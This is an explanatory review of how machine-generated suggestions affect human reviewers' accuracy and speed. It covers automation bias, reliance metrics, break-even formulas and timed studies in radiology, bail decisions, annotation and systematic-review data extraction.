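# How showing reviewers machine-generated candidate answers affects their accuracy and effort

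## The review task and how its accuracy is measured

In machine-assisted review, a computer system proposes an answer to each item and a person, the *reviewer*, makes the final decision. Hospitals, police laboratories and companies that label data use it, usually because the machine is fast but they don't want to rely on it alone. A *candidate* is any answer the machine proposes for the reviewer to accept, change or reject. A *suggestion* is a single candidate shown on the screen as the proposed answer. Reviewers see candidates in *assisted review* and judge the same items without them in *unaided review*.

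People who show reviewers machine-generated candidate answers expect this to save time and prevent errors. Whether it does depends on how reviewers use the answers when making their decisions, and researchers have disagreed for years about how to count errors.

### One item, from machine to decision

In *pre-annotation*, a machine labels the data first, and people then check and correct the labels. Suppose a company wants to sort a million customer messages by subject. A language model labels one message "billing", and a reviewer sees the message and label side by side and either confirms the label or picks another. Beck, Eckman and colleagues note in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which reports an experiment on emissions tables, that developers of driverless cars and misinformation detectors depend on data labelled this way.

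In a fingerprint search, software compares a mark from a crime scene with the prints in a database and returns a list of the closest ones. An examiner then decides by eye whether any of them came from the same finger as the mark. The right print may not be on the list, so the examiner must be able to answer "none of these".

A program can outline a suspicious area on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) or propose a category for the whole image. Where it outlines nothing, the radiologist may take that as an all-clear. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a purported AI gave wrong suggestions on mammograms. Accuracy also fell among more experienced radiologists, but by less.

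### Unaided reviewer, machine alone, assisted reviewer

To decide whether to buy such a program, a clinic would also need to know how often the program is wrong and how accurately its own radiologists read the same images without help. A full evaluation therefore measures the accuracy of the unaided reviewer, the machine alone and the assisted reviewer, all on the same kind of item. Subtracting unaided accuracy from assisted accuracy shows how much the machine helped the person. Subtracting the machine's accuracy instead shows how much the person added, which is negative if the assisted reviewer is less accurate than the machine alone.

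Experiments on people working with AI often don't measure how well the AI does alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on work with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53, where g (Hedges' g) is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also scored the AI by itself. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered mostly older systems, found a similar shortfall (g = −0.23). In that analysis, combinations outperformed the better of the two where people were stronger than the AI, and did worse where the AI was stronger.

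These averages are a good reason to measure all three, but they are a poor basis for predicting the results of any particular review job because they mix decision tasks with creative ones and accuracy with speed, and the results vary enormously between experiments. AI agents also did the searching and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and humans audited only 30 papers at each stage.

Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the true answer. Experts can usually determine the correct label for a text, but in some other jobs the decision prevents anyone from learning the true answer. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) had to work around this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which reports a trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail, and a risk-assessment formula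 recommends one or the other. Once the judge requires cash, nobody learns how the person would have behaved after release on a signature.

The researchers showed the judge the recommendation in a random subset of cases, so the share of people who would behave well on a signature release, without bail, is the same in cases with and without it. The judge releases some of these people, whom the researchers can count, and needlessly imposes bail on the others, whom they cannot identify. Because the two groups add up to the same total share with and without the recommendation, any rise in the share correctly released means an equal fall in the share needlessly given bail. The researchers can also observe misconduct among released people, so they can calculate the difference between the assisted and unaided error rates, although they cannot calculate either rate by itself. For the recommendation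 alone, which never decided a case, the design gives only upper and lower bounds. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate, and always following it tended to give worse results than the judge's decisions.

### Automation bias, anchoring, over-reliance and under-reliance

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) take this definition from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues and trace the concept to research on aviation and healthcare. *Anchoring* is the shift of a final judgement towards a value seen earlier, whether or not a machine produced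 that value. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong machine answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct ones.

In an invented example, a program correctly marks a nodule on a lung scan but gives its width as 8 millimetres when the true width is 12. It also misses a second nodule.

- A radiologist who copies the 8 into the report without measuring commits an error of commission. If she also skips the rest of the lung because it carries no mark, and so misses the second nodule, she adds an error of omission. Both come from automation bias.
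- A colleague measures the nodule himself but, with the 8 in mind, settles on 10. That is anchoring, and an 8 in the referral letter could have pulled him the same way.
- Over-reliance covers every report that leaves the 8 standing, even one by a radiologist who measured with care and got 8 on her own.
- Had the program correctly given 12 and a distrustful radiologist replaced it with 8, that would be under-reliance.

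Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes that automation bias and anchoring can produce. Reviewers' final answers alone are not enough to identify the cause. A log of what they looked at may not be enough either, because some people in human-factors experiments followed wrong advice even after opening all the information that contradicted it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured omission and commission errors against an unaided control. They had 120 medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Without alerts, the students missed this medicine (an omission error) in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced these misses to 8.3%. When the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine and wrongly flagged a safe one, the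 students missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of scenarios and left out the safe one (a commission error) in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

The control group let through nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions, so the faulty system accounts for about 29 percentage points of the 77.8%. Some of that increase may come from the false alert, because the system's two faults always occurred together, and a student who thought they had already found the error in a list had less reason to keep looking.

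### Why agreement does not show over-reliance

The easiest measure to record in a review system is how often the reviewer's final answer matches the machine's. Two competent parties will often agree simply because both are right, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show deference. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of cases where the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 points, and the rest of the agreement would have occurred anyway. This increase is evidence of influence, which is good or bad depending on whether the machine was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy.

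Other measures isolate the machine's influence better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the *switch fraction*, which is how often people abandon an initial answer for the machine's, and the *weight of advice*, which is how far they move towards the machine's answer on a continuous scale. If a radiologist first measures a nodule at 12 millimetres, sees the program's measurement of 8 and settles on 10, the weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved half the way. Neither measure takes the nodule's true width into account, so they can't distinguish a sensible change of mind from a harmful one.

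Beck and colleagues bring the truth in by sorting suggestions into right and wrong before they count anything:

Undercorrection = wrong suggestions that reviewers accept ÷ all wrong suggestions

Overcorrection = right suggestions that reviewers mark as wrong ÷ all right suggestions

Undercorrection is calculated only over the items the machine got wrong, so it can reveal missed errors that accuracy over all items hides. If a machine is right on 95 items out of 100, a reviewer who accepts every answer scores 95% accuracy, all of it due to the machine, with 100% undercorrection.

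### The net effect of a suggestion on accuracy

Assistance can improve answers where the suggestion is right and damage them where it is wrong. To weigh one against the other, let p be the share of right suggestions. Let h1 and h0 be the assisted reviewer's accuracy when the suggestion is right and when it is wrong. Let u1 and u0 be unaided accuracy on those same items; unaided reviewers see no suggestion, but the researcher can still sort their items by whether the machine got them right. Then

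Unaided accuracy = p × u1 + (1 − p) × u0

Assisted accuracy = p × h1 + (1 − p) × h0

and subtracting the upper line from the lower gives

Net effect = p(h1 − u1) − (1 − p)(u0 − h0)

The term p(h1 − u1) is the gain on items with a correct suggestion, and (1 − p)(u0 − h0) is the loss on items with an incorrect one. If the reviewer only marks each suggestion "correct" or "incorrect", h1 equals one minus overcorrection and h0 equals one minus undercorrection. If the reviewer must also supply the right answer, h0 can be lower, because they may spot an error but replace it with another.

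In an invented example, the machine is right on 90% of items (p = 0.90). Unaided reviewers are right on 85% of those items (u1 = 0.85) and 60% of the rest (u0 = 0.60), as expected if the items the machine gets wrong are hard for everybody. Assisted reviewers are right on 95% (h1 = 0.95) and 40% (h0 = 0.40) respectively. Unaided accuracy is 0.765 + 0.060 = 82.5%, and assisted accuracy is 0.855 + 0.040 = 89.5%. Assistance therefore raises accuracy by seven percentage points (0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.07).

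Each wrong suggestion in this example costs twice as much accuracy as a right one brings (0.20 against 0.10), so assistance needs two right suggestions for every wrong one to break even. Setting the net effect to zero gives

Break-even p = (u0 − h0) ÷ [(h1 − u1) + (u0 − h0)] = 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 2/3

and below that share the suggestions do more harm than good. The same calculation works on real data. The students of Lyell and colleagues caught 50.9% of dangerous medicines without alerts, 91.7% with correct alerts and 22.2% with the faulty ones, which puts the break-even point at about 41%. That figure leaves out the safe medicines that patients lose to false alerts, and a hospital would want to count those too.

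The formula assumes that reviewers behave the same way whatever the value of p, which may not be true. People who find a machine almost always right may check it less, and h0 would then fall as p rises. Experimenters also often plant many wrong suggestions to have enough of them to study, and the overall accuracy in such an experiment is weak evidence of how accurate reviewers would be with a machine that seldom errs. One can recompute the net effect with the machine's real p, provided that reviewers would behave the same at the real error rate.

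The invented machine is right 90% of the time. The assisted reviewer is right 89.5% of the time, which is better than the unaided reviewer but worse than the machine. Over 1,000 items, the reviewer corrects 40 of the machine's 100 errors but gets wrong 45 of the 900 items the machine answered correctly. The assisted reviewer beats the machine only when corrections outnumber new errors, that is, when (1 − p) × h0 is larger than p × (1 − h1). With h0 = 0.4 and h1 = 0.95, this holds when p is below 8/9. When p is between 2/3 and 8/9, the assisted reviewer is more accurate than either the machine or the unaided reviewer. Above 8/9, the reviewer on average lowers accuracy below the machine's.

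Average accuracy counts every error equally, even though some errors are more serious than others. The 40 repaired errors might be missed cancers, and the 45 spoiled answers might be needless second scans. The bail study accounts for this by weighting a needless bail order relative to a release that goes wrong, and which arrangement performs better can depend on that weight.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

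The reviewer in the example makes 105 errors, accepting 60 wrong suggestions and rejecting 45 right ones. By the usual definition, the main fault is over-reliance. Yet the reviewer would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, which looks like under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to this contradiction in published experiments. They propose measuring reliance as the probability that the reviewer goes with the machine's answer when it differs from the reviewer's own.

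This requires a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the suggestion. The following breakdown of the invented figures assumes that the items are yes-or-no questions, that reviewers noted an answer first, and that nobody who already agreed with the machine changed their mind.

| Machine's answer | Reviewer's first answer | Items | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 765 | 765 |
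| right | wrong | 135 | 90 |
| wrong | right | 60 | 40 |
| wrong | wrong | 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **895** |

Of the 60 wrong suggestions that survived review, 40 matched a mistake the reviewer had already made independently, and the other 20 misled the reviewer. Two widely used measures are calculated from only the middle rows of the table, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas. *Relative AI reliance* is how often reviewers switched to the machine's answer when they were initially wrong and the machine was right (90 of 135 items, or 67%). *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the machine was wrong (40 of 60, also 67%).

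The framework of Guo and colleagues splits the lost accuracy by cause. Reviewer and machine disagree on 195 items, and the reviewer follows the machine on 110 of them (90 rightly, 20 wrongly). A reviewer who could always tell which of the two was right would follow the machine on 135 and finish with 960 right answers. One who followed it on only 110, all of them rightly, would finish with 935. So 25 of the 65 missing right answers come from following the machine too seldom (*reliance loss*), and 40 come from following it on the wrong items (*discrimination loss*). Urging this reviewer to trust the machine more would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two. Real items may not contain enough information for perfect choices, so the framework sets its ceiling at what a rational person could achieve with the information available.

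Researchers have not settled on a standard way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that claimed to measure it. Ten used the older definition, which is based only on the advice and the final answer, and ten used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The other two classified each decision to change or keep an answer as a beneficial or harmful influence of the technology. In 20 of the 22, participants answered before they saw the advice, which may itself alter how people review. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the measures have had little testing with experts such as radiologists or fingerprint examiners.

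A score that pools trials with right and wrong advice can hide where an improvement comes from. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, a pooled score, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the experiment's two comparisons, but the gain came from trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

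Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by results. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a machine that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to that machine acts sensibly, but on the rare items the machine gets wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever is *expected* to do better, given what the person could know at the time. This is fairer to the reviewer but harder to apply, because someone has to estimate those expectations for each item.

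The other example concerns two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images with a machine that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether it is right, so they accept its correct answers and otherwise rely on their own judgment. Their reliance on the machine is identical and practically faultless, but Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82%, and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

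## When suggestions save reviewers time

A hospital or data-labelling company may be content with suggestions that leave accuracy unchanged, as long as its reviewers get through more items in a day. Whether they do depends on how long they take to check a suggestion, and correct it if it is wrong, compared with answering from scratch.

### Reading, accepting and correcting

Let r be the time a reviewer takes to read an item together with its suggestion, q the share of suggestions the reviewer accepts, a the time it takes to accept one and c the time it takes to correct one. Then

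Assisted time per item = r + q × a + (1 − q) × c

In an invented example, a reviewer needs 60 seconds per item without suggestions. With them, she reads for 30 seconds, then takes 5 seconds to accept the suggestion or 50 to correct it. If she accepts 90% of the suggestions, the average item takes her 30 + 4.5 + 5 = 39.5 seconds, about a third less. If she accepts 40%, it takes 30 + 2 + 30 = 62 seconds, so she would work faster without them.

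An accepted suggestion takes her 35 seconds in all, which saves 25. A rejected one takes 80, which loses 20, because she has read an answer that she then has to replace. Writing t for the unaided time, she breaks even at

Break-even q = (r + c − t) ÷ (c − a) = 20 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.44

If reading and accepting a suggestion takes as long as answering unaided (r + a = t), even a machine that is always right saves no time. This can happen with short items. Someone who sees at a glance that a customer's message is about billing saves no time by having a "billing" label beside it.

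### Time saved by checking less

The acceptance rate q counts every suggestion the reviewer accepts, including the wrong ones, so a reviewer who misses more errors has a higher q and finishes sooner. A reviewer who skims also lowers r. Some of the time saved may therefore come from less thorough checking.

Suppose the machine in the example is right on 80 items out of 100. A careful reviewer reads for 30 seconds, accepts the 80 right suggestions and overlooks 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so her q is 0.85. A colleague reads for only 10 seconds and overlooks 15 of the 20, so his q is 0.95. Both correct the rest properly. A third reviewer works unaided and makes 8 errors. To compare them, their manager has to put a price on errors as well as on time:

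Cost per item = time × wage + share of errors × cost of one error

At a wage of $36 an hour, a second of labour costs one cent.

| | Time per item | Errors per 100 items | Cost per item if an error costs $1 | Cost per item if an error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 s | 8 | $0.68 | $1.40 |
| Assisted, careful | 41.75 s | 5 | $0.47 | $0.92 |
| Assisted, skimming | 17.25 s | 15 | $0.32 | $1.67 |

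The skimming reviewer is by far the fastest. His work also costs the least if each error costs less than $2.45, which may be true of a mislabelled customer message. At $10 an error, his work costs more than review without suggestions. A time saving is therefore hard to interpret without an error count from the same experiment.

### When most suggestions need correction

FrameNet is a database of word meanings organised by *frames*, the typical scenes that words bring to mind, such as buying or selling. To annotate a text, a linguist picks a frame for each relevant word and marks the parts of the sentence that name the participants in the scene. The Brazilian version has 1,429 frames, so the work is slow, and machine suggestions that narrow the choice ought to help.

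Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, timed five annotators on 12 television news stories with 311 sentences. Each annotator first labelled some of the stories by hand, then revised others for which LOME, a program built on a language model, had already proposed frames and participants. The average time fell from 14.96 to 12.97 minutes per sentence, a saving of 13%. The annotators accepted only 6.61% of the suggestions unchanged and deleted 19.68%.

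With an acceptance rate this low, the reviewer in the invented example would need 77 seconds per item instead of 60. The FrameNet annotators could still save a little time because most of their corrections were partial. Changing one participant and keeping the frame takes less work than annotating a sentence from scratch, so c can be well below the unaided time.

Even this small saving is doubtful. Assisted annotation took longer in seven of the 12 stories, though in one by less than a second. Two stories account for the entire saving, and one of these contributed only three sentences to the timing. In the other ten, assisted annotation took about 40 seconds longer per sentence on average. Each story had a different annotator in the second phase, so the figures for single stories also reflect differences between annotators, not only the effect of the suggestions.

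The design probably favoured the suggestions too. The annotators did all the manual work first, so they had more practice before they saw any suggestions. The manual timing included choosing the frame and marking the participants, but the assisted timing included only edits and removals, so it may have left out time spent reading suggestions that needed no change. However, annotators labelled more expressions per story in the assisted phase (160 against 129), partly because they labelled sentences that had no labels from the manual phase.

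Belcavello and colleagues point out that their result matches a 2009 experiment in which Rehbein and colleagues also pre-annotated sentences with frames. Annotators in that experiment worked somewhat faster when the suggestions were correct labels with a few planted errors, but pre-annotation had no statistically significant effect on time.

### Reading that suggestions do not replace

Better suggestions don't guarantee a large saving either. *Integrating Manual and Automatic Annotation for the Creation of Discourse Network Data* (Haunss, Kuhn and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which six experienced annotators marked political claims in German newspaper articles about migration. Of the machine's 467 suggestions, 331 (71%) ended up in the final reference set. Two groups of three took turns working with and without suggestions over four rounds of ten articles each. With suggestions,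 the median time per passage fell from 39.9 to 35.6 seconds, or about 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for differences between annotators. Most of the gain came from two annotators. Two others worked at about the same speed with suggestions, and the remaining two were slightly slower.

The likely reason is that annotators had to read each article in full in both conditions, since the machine might have missed a claim. Suggestions could save them only the work of marking a passage and choosing a category, so r stayed close to the unaided time. The reading did help, because annotators with suggestions found 80% of claims, compared with 74% without suggestions and 73% for the machine alone.

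Haunss and colleagues also propose a much faster procedure, in which people no longer read the articles and only accept or reject the machine's suggestions. This procedure would miss the 27% of claims that the machine missed. But newspapers repeat important claims, and the machine found every claim that the same politician or organisation made on at least two different dates. The faster procedure may therefore suit researchers who want only the main lines of a debate, but not those who need every claim.

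Suggestions can save more when the reviewer is looking for one fact in a long document. For example, researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a medical question, have to find details such as the number of patients in each study and copy them into a table. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave two medical researchers 90 clinical trial papers each, with four extraction tasks per paper. Half of the tasks came with answers from LEADS, a language model trained for this work. These answers reduced the average time per task from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds (27%) and raised accuracy from 80% to 85%.

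Suggestions saved the least time on a study's basic characteristics and much more on trial results. Participants explained that the characteristics are usually in the abstract, where they are quick to find, while the results are deep in the paper. Even an imperfect answer helped them find the right passage. In the formula, the suggestion reduced r to the time needed to check that passage, while a researcher without a suggestion had to search the whole paper. The evidence is limited because it comes from two people who recorded their own times. Part of the team that built and tested LEADS also works at a company, Keiji AI.

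*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also found that assistance saved time. It compared the two methods within six systematic reviews that were already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 pieces of data. In the assisted method, versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the data and a person then verified them. This saved a median of 41 minutes per study without reducing overall accuracy. Assessors who did not know which method had produced which data found incorrect data in 9.0% of assisted cases and 11.0% of unaided ones. Serious errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%). The researchers found it hard to track working time consistently, so the time saving may be less reliable than the error rates.

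*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial on papers about infectious diseases, was less conclusive. Participants took 27.5 minutes on average with a language model and 34.5 without it. The estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, but it was measured on only nine extracted items with the model and 11 without. A person who gets one item in five wrong would still get all nine right about 13% of the time, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial rise in errors.

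*Screening* is an earlier step in a systematic review, in which someone goes through a long list of publications and discards those that don't belong. Wang and colleagues had 15 clinicians choose ten publications out of 30 on each of ten topics. For half of the topics, LEADS had ranked the publications and assessed them against the inclusion criteria. With LEADS, the average time per topic fell from 580 to 449 seconds, and the clinicians found 81% of the relevant publications, compared with 78% without it. They reported that they could deal quickly with publications at the top and bottom of the ranking but still had to look closely at those in the middle.

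Thirty publications is a very short list for this job, which often involves thousands, and the time saving may grow with the length of the list. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* tested TrialMind, an earlier system from the same group. Participants chose ten publications out of 100 and needed 44.2% less time when TrialMind had ranked them. Only two people took part, so comparing their time saving with the clinicians' gives only weak evidence that the saving grows with length.

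Few timed experiments have studied medical coding, in which staff translate patient records into standard codes, or record matching, in which they decide whether database entries describe the same person. Suggestions can probably save more time in coding, because a coder may have to search a long record for a single diagnosis, much as someone searches a trial paper for a result. Two short database entries take only moments to compare, and a reviewer shown a suggested "match" still has to read both.

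### Speed and agreement with the machine

The largest gain in speed was in *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), though the way reviewers achieved it is a reason for caution. Four policy experts labelled the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, choosing from a list of 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with suggestions from GPT-4. Average speed rose from 96.4 words per minute to 225.0 with suggestions, which would cut the time for 1,000 words from about ten and a half minutes to four and a half.

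These averages cover only three experts, because the researchers left out a fourth who had been interrupted. One of the three worked 18% faster with suggestions, another 133% and the last 280%. Each comparison is between two different interviews, so an easier or wordier text could account for part of the gain. The experts also had to think aloud as they worked, which people in an ordinary office don't do.

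Unaided experts chose only 44% of the topic labels that the model had assigned to the same paragraphs, while experts who saw the model's labels kept 71% of them. The experts who saw the labels therefore accepted many that unaided experts had not chosen. The task has no agreed right answers, so these extra labels weren't necessarily wrong, and some may have been sensible topics that an unaided reader would overlook. But the increase suggests that part of the speed came from settling for the model's answer.

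In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) adapted this design for school improvement plans, in which American head teachers set out their goals for the year. In the first stage, six analysts read 11 plans and drew up a list of topics. Two worked unaided, two received a list of topics from a language model, and two received the list with a warning not to rely on it too much. The unaided analysts took about 384 seconds per plan. The analysts with the list were 1.6 seconds faster, and those with the list and the warning were 126 seconds faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

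With two people per condition, the experiment was unlikely to detect a time saving of ordinary size. The standard error of 133 seconds gives the first difference a 95% confidence interval from more than four minutes faster to more than four minutes slower. According to the paper's abstract, language models increase efficiency, but in this analysis the only significant saving came when the model worked alone.

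In the second stage the analysts assigned topics to 12 new plans. They worked at 73.75 words per minute unaided, 71.15 with suggestions alone and 89.91 with suggestions and the warning. Their agreement with the model rose from 55% unaided to 73% with suggestions alone, so reviewers can evidently move towards the machine's answers without saving time. Akter and colleagues think the time the analysts spent comparing each suggestion with their own judgement, which would add to r, cancelled out the time the suggestions saved.

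Timing reviewers is a better way to learn whether suggestions save time than asking them. Choi and colleagues surveyed four experts before and after their experiment, and both times all four said they preferred to work with a language model, including one who had gained only 18% in speed. Since they all had this preference before they saw any suggestions, it can't be evidence that the suggestions made this job faster. Reviewers may prefer suggestions for other reasons, such as less tiring work, but an employer who pays by the hour would need to measure how long the work takes.

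### Practice and timekeeping

People get faster at a new task whether or not a machine helps them. In the German newspaper experiment, annotators took about 30 seconds less per article with each further round, and the suggestions appeared to save only somewhat more, 42 seconds. Because the two groups alternated, practice affected assisted and unaided work alike. The analysts of school plans always worked unaided first and with the warning last, so practice may explain why they were fastest at the end. Otherwise, it would be surprising for people to speed up after being told to be sceptical.

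Reviewers in the assisted condition may also have to do work that has nothing to do with the answer. If the form asks them to rate each suggestion or explain why they rejected it, the measured time includes that work. In the invented example, ten seconds of such questions would cancel almost half of the 20.5 seconds saved at an acceptance rate of 90%. The questions may be useful to the researchers, but a company that left them out would save more time than the experiment reported.

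Some published savings are much larger because the machine does nearly all the work. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* reviewed 25 studies of AI in literature reviews, and 17 of them reported that it cut the time by more than half. The largest savings, up to 99.8%, came from tools that keep a finished review up to date as new research appears. Savings of that size are a poor guide to what assisted review will save, because r alone would take more than the remaining time for anyone who still reads each item and checks a suggestion.

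### From time to cost

Akter and colleagues compare the cost of a language model, at most $0.004 per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with $48 per document for a human analyst. This comparison applies to replacing the analyst. An analyst who checks the model's suggestions still has to be paid, and in this study the suggestions on their own saved less than two seconds per plan. The $48 also comes from earlier work on removing names and other identifying details from medical notes. For the school plans, it would imply a wage of nearly $200 an hour, even counting the 90 minutes each analyst spent in group discussions.

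If errors are expensive, suggestions may be worth paying for even when they save no time. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, people collecting data from eye patients' records took 25.2 minutes per record and got 82.28% of the data right. With help from an AI system, they got 97.07% right, or about 15 fewer errors per 100 pieces of data. If an error costs $10 and labour costs $36 an hour, that improvement is worth about two and a half minutes of labour per piece of data.

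## How a suggested answer changes accuracy

People who collected data from eye patients' records made far fewer errors with an AI system's help. In other jobs, reviewers who see a suggestion make mistakes they would not have made alone. A suggestion can have either effect because it changes where the reviewer looks, which answer is easiest to record and how much checking seems necessary.

### From the suggestion to the recorded answer

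In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, the reviewer sees a table from a company report under a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, such as those from business travel, but not those from the electricity it buys. Without the suggestion, a reviewer would find the Scope 3 row and the 2020 column and read the number where they meet. With it, she may look for 533 instead and stop when she finds it. If 533 is the figure for another year, she will still find it and accept a wrong answer.

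Accepting the suggestion is also easier than rejecting it, because clicking "Correct" finishes the item, while rejecting it may mean typing in another value. A reviewer who believes the machine is usually right may see little point in looking at the table.

Automation bias affects how much a reviewer checks. She may accept the suggestion without reading it, or find the number but not check the row label. Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks everything, because it acts later, when she turns what she has seen into a final value. It requires a judgement where more than one answer is defensible. A table cell either contains 533 or doesn't, so anchoring has no effect there. But a doctor who estimates by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous could defend a range of numbers, and a suggestion of 60% can pull her estimate towards one end of that range.

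Experimenters can separate these effects by varying one thing at a time:

- They can have other reviewers judge the same items unaided, to find out how many errors occur without any suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast images, classifies an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong one. That rule also catches trainees who would have made the same mistake alone, so the count needs an unaided error rate beside it.
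- They can tell half of the reviewers that the suggestion comes from a person. If it has the same effect either way, trust in machines in particular is not the cause.
- They can make it more or less work to reject a suggestion, which measures the pull of the easier answer.
- If reviewers answer twice, first without the suggestion and then with it, a comparison group can answer twice without it. People change some of their answers on a second look anyway.

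### Errors that reviewers catch and miss

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid-task website. After a short tutorial, each person checked suggestions for ten tables. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand so they could control which ones were wrong and how, but presented them as the work of an AI. They imitated errors that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already labelled the tables, so the researchers knew the right values.

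The results come from the last seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one. Reviewers judged about two thirds of these suggestions correctly, a modest result given that rejecting every suggestion without looking would have been right 57% of the time.

The share of errors reviewers caught depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of the suggestions with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those with a number from the wrong year or scope. A number from the wrong year or scope still appears in the table, so a reviewer who only looks for it will find it. Reviewers caught 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

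Random guessing would have caught about half of those errors. Most reviewers probably found the suggested number where they expected it and saw nothing wrong, so more checking of the same kind would not have helped them. The suggestion may not have done any harm, because an unaided reviewer who misunderstood the rule might have copied the same number from the table. Beck and colleagues had no unaided group, so their experiment can't show whether the suggestion reduced accuracy.

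A lack of knowledge also led reviewers to reject a correct answer. The suggested answer for the Scope 2 emissions of the phone maker BlackBerry was technically correct, but 79% of reviewers marked it as wrong. Recognising that it was correct required knowing that companies can calculate emissions from bought electricity in two ways.

Reviewers spent about as long on items with wrong suggestions (54 seconds on average) as on items with right ones (55 seconds). A manager could not have used these averages to identify the difficult items.

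### Effort, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task, each at random for half of the reviewers. The first was effort, which they varied by requiring half of the reviewers to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The others only had to mark it. Reviewers who had to enter a value marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They missed more of the wrong suggestions (undercorrection) but marked fewer of the correct ones as wrong (overcorrection).

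Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. This small difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison but disappeared in a regression that controlled for reviewers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. The extra work of rejecting a suggestion seems to have made reviewers more willing to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. If the machine is usually right, this could even raise accuracy, because reviewers have many more chances to reject a right suggestion than to accept a wrong one. But a company that uses reviewers mainly to find the machine's errors would find fewer of them. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another do the extra work, so that reviewers don't make more work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion.

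Beck and colleagues also varied the first three suggestions, which were all correct for half of the reviewers and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how reviewers treated the next seven. The result is surprising, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three suggestions may be too few to form an impression, and reviewers who didn't notice the errors couldn't have learned from them.

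The third feature was a bonus of £0.75, on top of pay of £1.95, which half of the reviewers could win by being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus did not improve accuracy, but it was worth an average of only 7.5p per person, so a larger or more certain reward might still work. However, money can't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the rules, and the errors reviewers missed most were those that required understanding them.

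Reviewers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything the researchers varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the reviewers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more wrong suggestions, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. These differences remained in the regression. The reviewers who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who favoured AI.

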